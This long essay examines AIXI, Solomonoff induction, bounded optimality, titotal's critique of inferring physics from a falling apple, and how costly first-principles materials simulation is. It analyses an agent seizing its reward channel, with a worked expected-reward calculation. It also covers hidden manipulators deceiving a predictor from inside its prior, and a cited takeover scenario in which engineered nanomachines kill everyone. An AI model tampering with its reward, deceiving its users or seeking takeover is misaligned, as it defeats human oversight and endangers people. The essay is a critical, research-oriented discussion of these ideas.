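Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per round. Each program proposes an action and estimates its expected total reward. AIXItl first searches all possible proofs up to some length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate that reward. In each round it runs those programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

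This takes about 2<sup>l</sup> × t steps per round. For l = 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. If each gets one second, a single action takes 4 × 10²² years on one computer. Hardly any interesting program fits in 100 bits, which is only about 12 characters of text. At l = 399, or about 50 characters, giving each program a single step would exceed Lloyd's estimate of 10¹²⁰ operations for the universe.

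Hutter calls the factor of 2<sup>l</sup> "unreasonably large", and the search for proofs takes even more computation. If proofs can be up to 1,000 bits long, the search takes roughly 10³⁰⁷ steps, and Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs they concern. AIXItl could also miss a program that acts well but can't prove in time that it does.

People have built much smaller approximations of AIXI. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others replaced the set of all programs with a family of simple models that predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits, and the full search over futures with a random sample. The program learned noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player saw only part of the maze. Leike and Hutter mention this work as an impressive application of AIXI. But the program gained its speed by discarding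 nearly all of AIXI's hypotheses, and so lost the guarantee that it can learn any computable pattern.

### What AIXI shows about general intelligence

AIXI's definition fits on one line, and people have taken this as evidence that general intelligence can be specified. The argument partly works, because anyone who thinks no mechanical procedure could learn an unfamiliar world and plan in it has to say what the formula leaves out. AIXItl extends the point to finite machines. If some program of l bits acts well within t steps, and a short enough proof shows that it never overestimates its own performance, then AIXItl will do at least as well by AIXItl's own measure.

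That result assumes that a good program exists and gives no practical way to find one. Leike and Hutter show that a lookup table of AIXI's first few thousand actions would score almost as well as AIXI if the agent discounts distant rewards, but this result also assumes the table exists and gives no practical way to find it.

AIXI's definition also relies on somebody supplying a reward signal that measures success, which MIRI's diamond problem lacks. The definition specifies how to pursue a goal given that signal, but not which signal to use.

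### Would it seize the reward channel?

AIXI is defined to maximise the numbers that arrive at its reward input, wherever they come from. Hutter imagined that people would hand out these rewards and so decide what counted as good. But if AIXI learned that it could take control of the device that sends them, it would do so whenever that raised the expected total.

Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6 per round, and the maximum is 1. Taking over the device requires 10 rounds without reward and succeeds with probability 0.9, after which the agent receives 1 every round. If the takeover fails, the agent never gets another reward. With m rounds left, the expected total reward is 0.9 × (m − 10) for the takeover and 0.6m for honest work, so the takeover is better when m is greater than 30.

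This calculation does not need infinite computing power. A finite agent would reach the same conclusion if its goal really were the reward signal, it understood how the signal was produced, and it had the means to interfere. Unlimited intelligence only makes the second and third conditions easy to satisfy.

The first condition is the doubtful one for trained systems. AIXI's goal is reward because Hutter defined it that way. In training, reward is a tool for adjusting a system, and the finished system may pursue reward, pursue something that usually accompanied reward, or have no definite goal. The argument is therefore a good reason not to build a powerful agent that explicitly maximises a signal it can tamper with, but it is weaker evidence about what any particular trained system pursues.

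### Manipulators inside the prior

The malign-prior argument, which Paul Christiano set out in 2016, starts from the fact that the programs Solomonoff induction considers include simulations of entire universes. Some of those universes may have laws simple enough to be simulated by short programs, and intelligent beings may evolve in them.

Suppose such beings understand Solomonoff induction and guess that someone elsewhere is using it to make important decisions. They could work out which part of their universe a short program would be likely to read as its output, then copy the other party's observations there, symbol by symbol, until the program had matched all the data so far. They would then write a false symbol at a moment of their choosing. The predictor would give that symbol some weight because their program had been right every time before.

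The weight of the beings' program depends on its length compared with an honest program's. The honest program has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out one sensor in the universe, which may take many bits. The beings can deliberately target predictors whose decisions matter, so their program may save some of those bits. Christiano thought the beings could end up with a large share of the total weight. This is a guess, because the program lengths are uncomputable.

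Solomonoff's theorem limits the damage somewhat. Each false prediction reduces the manipulators' weight, and the total number of serious errors can't exceed a multiple of the length of the true program. But that program might be long, and the manipulators could need only one well-timed error to succeed.

Unlike the argument about reward, this one depends heavily on unlimited computing power. A predictor has to simulate a universe long enough for life to evolve before the manipulators can write anything. With any time limit t that a real computer could meet, AIXItl would cut their program off before then. A more general worry remains that a search through many possible programs might select one with aims of its own. Whether that happens depends on the particular search and what it can find, and we can learn little about either from the infinite sum.

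### When the choice of computer matters

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, and Solomonoff's definition doesn't specify a computer. The choice matters little for prediction. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains that a universal machine can imitate any other once it has read a suitable prefix. If the prefix is 100 bits long, no program becomes more than 100 bits longer, so switching computers adds only a fixed amount to the possible errors.

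No such guarantee exists for AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that an unlucky choice of computer can make it behave terribly for ever. For example, in the two-button box, a different computer might need only 1 bit instead of 5 for program D, the one where pressing R ends all payments. After the demonstration, D then has probability 8/11, B has 2/11 and C has 1/11. With m presses left, trying R is worth (5m − 2)/11 on average, while pressing L every time is worth m, so the agent never tries R, however many presses it has. Pressing L never changes these probabilities, because B, C and D all predict that L pays 1. If C is true and the agent has 100 presses, it collects 100 points instead of the 300 it could have had by pressing R.

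Under what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, AIXI keeps following an arbitrary policy because it expects disaster if it deviates. With the wrong computer, AIXI can also do worse than coin-tossing at predicting a sequence. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more. An AIXI defined with one computer can score close to the minimum on that measure when a different computer sets the weights, and with some computers, doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of computer.

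Such a computer is hard to dismiss as one nobody would choose, because it is hard to say what makes a computer perverse. Under a dogmatic prior with ε = 1/1000, the agent keeps to its policy unless it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, yet the bad computer needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the good one.

More computing power doesn't help here, because the agent lacks data about the other button. Leike and Hutter note that dogmatic priors can affect Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, and these may well be finite. They make an exception for some environments in which the agent can always recover from a mistake and looks ever further ahead. Forcing the agent to explore would eventually overcome a bad prior, but it would also make the agent try actions it has good reason to think are disastrous.

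Hutter gives a practical example of the same difficulty. A robot that starts out knowing nothing may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stop for good, with no chance to learn from the experience. He concludes that such a robot can't start from scratch.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI is also perfectly separated from its environment, as no real machine is. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who doesn't think the game is computing his thoughts. AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

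The simplest remedy would be to apply Solomonoff induction to actions and observations together, as one sequence that the universe produces. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested the assumption on a trivial world in which each observation copies the agent's last action. They proved that some sequences of actions prevent the agent from ever reliably learning this rule. However, these sequences are uncomputable, and the agent might never produce one. Rescaling the prior so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1 also removes the problem in deterministic worlds. The failure may therefore be due more to the mathematical details of the infinite prior than to the agent being part of its world.

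A more elaborate remedy uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. It sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. Researchers at MIRI used it to define a version of AIXI that can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer can approximate such an agent in the limit. The one serious limitation they see is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. It has no need to think faster, so it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself.

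*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same device. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, and their hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. This changes how the agents behave toward similar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard game theory recommends defecting even when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. An agent that predicts itself can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, and cooperate.

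Meulemans and colleagues also show that a preference for short programs favours universes with similar agents, because one description can serve for several of them. They suggest that the theory applies to current AI systems that predict both actions and observations. The idea that similar systems will act alike doesn't require infinite computing power. But the proofs assume that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, which is usually impossible for a finite agent because its universe is much bigger than it is.

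### The best program for a given machine

One can ask which program would do best on a particular machine, rather than what an unlimited agent would do. Horvitz (2013) applies an early version of this idea to medical decisions in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper he first presented in 1987. He treats the time spent thinking as one of the drawbacks to weigh in a decision. Exact reasoning with probabilities is NP-hard in the worst case, and a patient may not be able to wait for it.

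Suppose a correct treatment is worth 100 points. A rule of thumb gives an immediate answer that is right 80 per cent of the time, and a full analysis takes an hour and is right 95 per cent of the time. The full analysis is better if the delay loses less than 15 points, as it might for a slow disease. In an emergency the rule of thumb is better, even for someone who accepts the full theory of rational choice. Horvitz also argued that computer scientists focused too much on how long a method takes to finish, when the quality of its answer at the deadline is often what matters.

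But deciding how long to think also takes time. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress by judging the whole program from outside. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would achieve more, on average, in a given range of environments. All the program's thinking uses the machine's time, so any time it wastes lowers its score.

The button box shows how different this ideal is from AIXI. If the agent has two presses left after the demonstration and its machine can't remember whether a press earned anything, the best program presses L twice and earns 2 points. This program uses no probabilities, so it isn't a rough version of AIXI's calculation. With one bit of memory, the best program becomes "press R, and switch to L if it earns nothing". It earns 16/7 points on average, the same as AIXI, so more computing power wouldn't raise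 the score in this tiny world.

A bounded-optimal program is feasible to run by definition, and one must exist because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. The definition also allows for rules of thumb, which are hard to justify if AIXI is the standard.

Bounded optimality is much harder to use than AIXI's definition, however. AIXI has one formula for every computable world, whereas bounded optimality requires somebody to specify the machine, the environments and how often each occurs, and changing any of these can change the answer. Finding the best program also takes a huge search. A machine with room for 100-bit programs has about 10³⁰ of them, the same number that made AIXItl infeasible, though here the designer searches once instead of the agent searching in every round. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine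 faster by some constant factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. This makes proofs easier, but the constant may be large enough to matter in practice.

Psychologists apply the same idea to people. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of human thinking is a response to short lives, fixed brains and the inability to copy thoughts directly from one head to another. Any Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions are stored in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves and a method that fits in a short booklet. They aim first at intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Griffiths thinks that intermediate goals result from limited computation, and that a system with enough computation could plan directly to the final goal.

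If he is right, studying AIXI would mislead us about how any finite agent thinks, because AIXI has no use for intermediate goals. Human thought may be a poor guide to AI for a similar reason. Griffiths points out that AI systems can draw on many lifetimes of experience and copy what one has learned to another, so the best program for their hardware may be very different from the best program for a brain.

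Resource-rational explanations of this kind are easy to produce after the fact, because almost any habit looks like a sensible compromise if the researcher can choose whatever estimate of mental effort fits it. To test such an explanation, someone has to measure that effort independently and predict the behaviour from it.

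## Inferring the laws of physics from three frames of a falling apple

Solomonoff induction can learn from very little data if computation is unlimited. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky applied this ideal to a webcam and made a much-disputed claim about how much physics a superintelligence could learn from less than a tenth of a second of video.

Yudkowsky writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. Such a superintelligence gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it correctly after every observation. General relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but it would be "under direct consideration". He adds that the superintelligence might guess it from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

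### The story behind the claim

In the story, people with an average IQ of 140 see stars brighten and dim, one star a second. The changes encode a message of 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte, which takes a month and a half to arrive. Ten years later a second message begins. By then physicists have two leading theories. One treats the message as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a simple computation on a grid. The first 128 bits of the second message fit the picture theory and rule out the grid theory. The third message forces the physicists to revise their laws of motion, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

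The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings who are running our universe as a simulation. Humanity outwits them in three of their days, or half a billion human years, which makes the humans about 60 billion times faster.

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that people, including Einstein, use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He agrees with those who say that finite data can support only so many conclusions, but says the limit is far higher than they imagine. Each additional bit of data can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining probability, so a million bits could in theory eliminate a great deal. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to this limit.

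The physicists in the story have almost unlimited time to think about each bit. They also have everything they already know about mathematics, physics and evolution from living in their own world, which is easier to overlook. Yudkowsky thinks mathematicians would have invented most of the mathematics anyway. But we can't learn from the story how far someone could get who had observed only the message. The story is also fiction, so the physicists succeed because the author decided that they would.

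### What the fall records

At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame falls 0.54 cm by the second and another 1.63 cm by the third. Dividing the difference between these distances, 1.09 cm, by the square of the time between frames, 1/30 of a second, gives 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity.

Three positions can't show that the apple's acceleration is constant, because some combination of starting position, starting speed and constant acceleration will fit any three positions exactly. Testing whether the acceleration is constant requires at least a fourth frame.

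Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of roughly GM/Rc², or 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of 2.18 cm, the difference is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the radius of an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the camera would have to locate the apple to within about one 66-millionth of a pixel. Even that wouldn't be enough, because Newton's theory with a very slightly different value of g would fit the same three positions, and the superintelligence has no independent way to know g.

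Newton held that gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, so the apple's weight increases as it falls, by about 7 parts in a billion over 2.18 cm. The apple's motion therefore gives no reason to prefer Newton's law to a constant downward pull.

### titotal's investigation

In the April 2023 post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim by estimating what a webcam could detect. The post does not simulate what a superintelligence would infer.

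titotal assumes that the superintelligence has no other information and takes the claim to mean that it would rank Newtonian gravity near the top after three frames, and give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. That is a stronger claim about relativity than Yudkowsky's, and titotal acknowledges that other readings are possible.

titotal grants that the first few frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre move farther than those near its edges, while some markings disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. A superintelligence could work out from this that it is looking at a flat image of a solid object. But the returns diminish quickly. Frame 2,001 shows almost nothing about falling that the first 2,000 didn't.

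Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against the idea that all masses attract. They do attract, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is only about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Alone in a vacuum, each apple would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, apparently from forgetting to divide the force by the apple's mass, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more.

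Averaging over a huge number of videos wouldn't solve this, titotal argues, because the wind isn't purely random. Two apples close together change the flow of air around them, and the air may push them together slightly. More video would allow a more precise measurement of the combined effect, but wouldn't separate the effect of the air from that of gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls by using a 160 kg ball and a delicate balance, and enclosing the whole apparatus to keep out draughts.

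Several explanations simpler than Newton's also fit the video. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might accelerate naturally unless something stops them, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away. titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, counts heavily against it.

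That may be too harsh, since a superintelligence would hardly assume that the world stops at the edge of the frame. Readers also pointed out that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. The spaceship example is also awkward for titotal's case, because Einstein started from the thought that a physicist in an accelerating lift couldn't tell the acceleration from gravity. One of the simple rivals to general relativity is therefore also a step towards it. These are good reasons to think that a superintelligence would come up with the right idea, but they don't give it a way to check whether the idea is right.

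The evidence that convinced physicists of general relativity came from astronomy, and a webcam pointed at an apple would not record it. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. titotal puts the discrepancy at 38 arcseconds a century, but the accepted figure, given in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), is about 43. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what a Newtonian estimate gives.

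Near the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and of grass are both computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. Some readers objected that a person in a real universe still made the pictures, so the pictures are indirect evidence about a universe that contains people and computers. But many possible sets of laws might allow for people and computers.

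### What counts as considering a theory

Much of the disagreement depends on what "under direct consideration" means. Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory from the start, so an ideal reasoner would be considering general relativity before the first frame. If the program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than one for a constant pull, it starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, of the other program's weight. Watching the apple doesn't change that ratio if the two programs predict the same pixels.

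The claim therefore depends much more on how simple general relativity is than on the apple. The theory's central equation fits on one line, and some readers suspected that a mind familiar with the geometry of curved space would find it about as simple as Newton's law. A program that solves the equation is much longer, but Solomonoff induction penalizes length and not running time, so a program that states the law briefly and then solves it by a slow general method may not be much longer than one for Newton's law. The theory also looks simpler to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, as Einstein did. The reasoner would have to infer those from the frames as well.

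### Shadows, droplets and the size of the laws

The most common reply to titotal is that a picture contains far more than the position of an apple. Shadows show where the light comes from and roughly how large its source is. Water droplets on the apple's skin bend light, and grass droops in a way that depends on its weight and stiffness. Readers thought light was a more promising route to relativity than the apple's fall, because a superintelligence that worked out the laws of electromagnetism from optical effects could then derive special relativity.

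A webcam, however, records very little about light. For each pixel, it stores only the total brightness through a red, a green and a blue filter. Nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from these three numbers, and an ordinary camera isn't sensitive enough to accidentally record the fine lines in sunlight that reveal which elements are present. Grass poses similar problems. Its stiffness depends on the internal structure of its cells, which the camera can't see, and its density is unknown.

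One reader added numbers to the reply, guessing that general relativity or quantum field theory, written as a computer program, would take less than a kilobyte. A couple of images hold megabytes, so they should contain plenty of data to identify the laws.

Another reader objected that the laws alone don't predict any pixels. A complete program also has to specify a planet with apples on it, and a camera's position and direction. This part could be far longer than the laws. The first reader guessed that it might take a megabyte, which would use up much of the surplus. Solomonoff induction penalises the total length, so it might favour stranger laws that are easier to connect to the picture. All these sizes are guesses, since nobody has written such a program.

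The size of an image file also isn't a good measure of how much it reveals about physics. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, whose image would reveal hardly more than a Game Boy camera's.

### Enough data and enough search

Even if the kilobyte estimate is right, it suggests only that the data could single out the right program, not that anyone could find that program.

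A kilobyte is 8,192 bits, so there are 2⁸¹⁹² possible programs of that length. If they all start out equally likely and each useful bit of data eliminates half of those remaining, about 8,192 useful bits will leave one. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7.4 million bits. If one bit in 900 were useful in this way, a single frame would be enough to infer the laws.

But running each of the 2⁸¹⁹² (about 10²⁴⁶⁶) programs for a single step would take 10²³⁴⁶ times the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimates for the universe so far. Testing a theory of everything would probably take far more than one step, because the program might have to simulate a universe from its beginning until an apple appears in front of a camera.

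Having the data doesn't make the search easy, just as having a 400-digit number doesn't make it easy to factor. Unlimited search also can't make up for missing data, because examining every possible program won't rule out either of two theories that predict the same three frames.

A search doesn't have to enumerate every possibility, and Einstein's didn't. One reader suggested that a superintelligence would first build a rough model of what it sees, then look for simple theories that could explain it, guided by clues such as symmetry. Chess programs similarly use pruning and evaluation to avoid enumerating every possibility. A superintelligence might be enormously better than people at this kind of search, but we can't infer how much better, or how much computation it would need, from the sizes of the program and the image.

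Real programs have found laws of physics when people narrowed the search for them. BBC Science Focus describes a 2009 Cornell program that learned Newton's second law and the conservation of momentum from a swinging pendulum, and a 2018 MIT program that worked out the laws of several simulated worlds from a bouncing ball. The Cornell researchers had picked a heavy pendulum, for which air resistance hardly matters, and turned the video into a few measurements. A superintelligence looking at raw pixels would have to extract such measurements itself.

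The journalist 张 (2026) describes a less tidy result in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, drawing on a report by Philip Ball in Nature. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model the orbits of many imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would discover the law of gravity. The model learned a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. The data were clean and came from a single simple law, so the fault lay in the search, or in training the model to predict orbits when the researchers wanted an explanation.

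### The Einstein test

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a practical test of whether a language model trained only on what people had written by 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

This test is much easier than the webcam one because the model could read about electromagnetism, special relativity, curved geometry and Mercury's orbit, all of which the superintelligence would have to reconstruct from pixels. Passing it therefore wouldn't show that three frames are enough. But the test does separate the two questions. We know the information available in Einstein's time was nearly sufficient, because Einstein used it, so a failure would suggest a problem with the search.

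The researcher Michael Hla has made the best-known attempt. He trained his model, Machina Mirabilis, on texts written before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe by 1900, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, along with Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. 张 reports that the model once described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books. Even a success would have depended a good deal on the prompt, since the lift was one of Einstein's main insights.

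Hla used reinforcement learning to train a version called *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* to explain why 19th-century physics can't account for certain experiments. He also built *GPT-1905*, which has 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and trained it on about 40 billion tokens (fragments of words). Both models are tiny by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence about what a much larger model could do with the same knowledge.

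Old texts are also hard to use. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English. They found that models learn only 30 per cent as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions of old pages as from human ones. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, presumably because some documents had the wrong date or included later notes.

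Leaks like these could ruin an Einstein test, because a single modern footnote might reveal the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures them with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that correctly answers questions about events after its cut-off was probably trained on later text. This can detect leaks, but a model could fail all of these questions and still have been trained on a page about relativity.

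Disguising the physics and giving it to a modern model doesn't work either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a 20-billion-parameter model to pick out which of two theories reinterpreted the existing physics. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and about half the time, no better than guessing, without them. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time because the formula is recognisable whatever letters it uses.

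*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends artificial worlds with hidden laws as another kind of test. Nobody has written about the laws of an invented world, so they can't leak into a model's training data. Mullainathan's test with planets lacks this advantage because any physics textbook contains the law they follow, though his model still failed to find it.

Some researchers expect language models to fail however good the test is. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein had too little data to infer general relativity by finding patterns. He concedes that a language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it can't invent them. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he expects that a system trained to reduce its errors would have explained Mercury's orbit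 by adding a hidden planet called Vulcan, as astronomers did at the time.

Zahavy's history supports Yudkowsky on one point, that a good theorist can get a long way with few observations. Zahavy's conclusion about language models is harder to accept. Einstein had another clue besides Mercury's orbit. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, but special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. A system that can reason about theories could notice that conflict without any new data. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model can resolve such a conflict in an original way, and those done so far have used small models.

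Larger models already work on open problems in physics, with all of modern science to draw on. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, which he released on 25 November. The project used about 400 million tokens. Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he blamed on the AI, and Peter Woit called the paper a publicity stunt. As Science 2.0 argues, physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity but lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. An AI system might add a better one, but someone would still have to make observations that could distinguish it from the others.

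## Designing materials, proteins and nanomachines by calculation alone

An AI system that can read the internet can look up the laws of physics instead of inferring them from a webcam. For about a century, physicists have known the equations that govern ordinary matter. Some people conclude that a superintelligence could design working technology with few or no experiments by using first-principles simulation, which means computing how a system's particles behave from the basic laws. They assume that engineers test prototypes mainly because their simulations are too slow and too crude to trust.

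In Yudkowsky's best-known example, from *AGI Ruin* (2022), a superintelligence designs molecular machines by calculation, gets people to make the first ones without knowing what they are for, and uses them to kill everyone. He presents this as a lower bound on what such a system could do, so showing that this plan would fail doesn't rule out others.

The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to equations much too complicated to solve. Ignoring that difficulty also means ignoring the time that experiments take, because a perfect simulation would make them unnecessary.

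### What an exact calculation costs

In a second post from 2023, titotal tested the idea on the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The gap determines an LED's colour and which light a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it. titotal asked how long it would take to calculate the gap of any material to within 1 per cent, given only its composition and crystal structure.

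In theory, designing materials, proteins and nanomachines by calculation only requires solving the Schrödinger equation. But electrons repel one another, so nobody can solve it for each electron separately. The quantum state assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If a grid has K points in each dimension, one electron has K³ possible positions and N electrons have K<sup>3N</sup> possible arrangements.

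A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only ten points per dimension, their state takes 10⁸⁴ numbers to write down. By Lloyd's estimate the universe could just about store them, but it would run out of room at 30 electrons. A thousand electrons would take 10³⁰⁰⁰ numbers. (titotal gives titanium dioxide as an example of this size, but the repeating unit of its most common crystal has only 76 electrons, which would take 10²²⁸.)

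Electrons are identical, so the table doesn't need a separate number for each way of swapping them. This reduces the salt example to about 2 × 10⁵⁴ numbers, which is still far too many to store.

However, nobody has shown that predicting a band gap requires such a table. *Neural network backflow for ab-initio solid calculations* (2026) describes one alternative, a neural network that calculates the number for each arrangement of electrons when it is needed, so the computer stores only the network. The method had already worked well on molecules, and the paper extends it to energy calculations for graphene and silicon. The network is an approximation, and a small one is not guaranteed to be good enough for every material.

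A quantum computer would avoid the table in another way. The state of n quantum bits, or qubits, also takes 2ⁿ numbers to describe, so 280 qubits could represent the salt example and about 10,000 could represent the thousand electrons. Such a machine could efficiently simulate how the electrons move. But most calculations about materials start from the state of lowest energy, and as far as anyone knows, finding that state can take exponential time in the worst case even on a quantum computer. The qubits would also have to be reliable, and engineers expect to need many physical qubits for each reliable one. Quantinuum's Helios computer, launched in November 2025, has 98 physical qubits. titotal thought quantum computers might help with some chemistry problems, but not for many years.

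### Trading accuracy for speed

Physicists normally use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), works with the density of electrons at each point in space. On the ten-point grid this takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. DFT is exact in principle, but nobody knows the formula for the term that accounts for the subtler interactions between electrons. The local density approximation (LDA) calculates this term at each point as if the electrons there belonged to a uniform gas.

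A more elaborate method called GW calculates how the other electrons respond when one electron arrives or leaves. LDA's running time grows roughly as N³ and GW's as N⁴. titotal assumed that a 128-core computer takes one minute to do an LDA calculation with 100 valence electrons (the outer electrons, which matter most) and worked out the other running times from these growth rates.

| Valence electrons | LDA | GW |
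|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, but a calculation that takes 19,000 years is still impractical. The table may even understate how long GW takes, because titotal ignored every difference between the methods except their growth rates. Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*, estimate that an accurate GW calculation takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as a basic DFT calculation, based on timings for a crystal with two atoms in its repeating unit. However, a computer a million times faster would reduce the 19,000 years to a week.

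More time wouldn't improve accuracy. LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. Fast versions of GW are sometimes off by 20 per cent, and in the 2006 comparison that titotal cites, a fuller version was off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. titotal calls the original question a trick because no known method could guarantee accuracy to within 1 per cent, however long it ran.

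titotal also writes that there is a hard mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can achieve in finite time. For a given computer and deadline that must be true, but nobody knows where the limit lies for band gaps. The errors of GW only tell us about GW.

### The best calculations so far

*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison since then. It started from 472 measured band gaps and compared four versions of GW with two of the best DFT formulas. On the 94 materials that every method could handle, the DFT formulas were wrong by 0.58 and 0.82 electronvolts (eV) on average, and the best version of GW by 0.30 eV.

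An error of 0.3 eV is large enough to get the color of an LED wrong. An LED with a gap of 2.3 eV emits green light, while a gap of 2.0 eV gives orange-red and a gap of 2.6 eV gives blue.

The accuracy also required a lot of computation. Großmann and colleagues had to limit the more demanding versions of GW to crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit. Even then, the best version produced a result for only 101 of 171 materials before running out of memory or time. The whole project used several million processor hours.

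Some of the accuracy also comes from errors that cancel. The best version of GW gives diamond a gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. But the calculation leaves out atomic vibrations, which lower diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV. The result is close only because another approximation makes the gap too small by a similar amount. With simpler versions of GW, Großmann and colleagues got worse results starting from PBE than from LDA, even though PBE is the more refined DFT formula, because LDA's larger errors offset more of GW's errors.

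*Accidental accuracy and vertex corrections in GW* (2026) reports a similar result for a simplified model of interacting electrons that a computer can solve exactly. Adding one of the corrections that GW leaves out made the predicted gap less accurate. A model system can't show how often this happens in real materials, but it shows that including more of the physics doesn't always improve the answer.

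Coupled-cluster theory is more systematic, and can approach the exact solution by including larger and larger groups of electrons that change state together. In *Reaching the thermodynamic limit of periodic CCSD cohesive energies and band gaps*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied eight simple crystals with the version that includes single electrons and pairs, using up to 1,152 processor cores. The calculated band gaps still differed from experiment by about 0.4 eV on average. With this version, doubling the number of atoms in the repeating unit multiplies the running time by 64. Li and colleagues also increased the number of points at which they sampled the electrons' possible momenta from 64, the previous maximum, to 216, which alone makes a calculation about 130 times longer. Including groups of three electrons would take even more computation.

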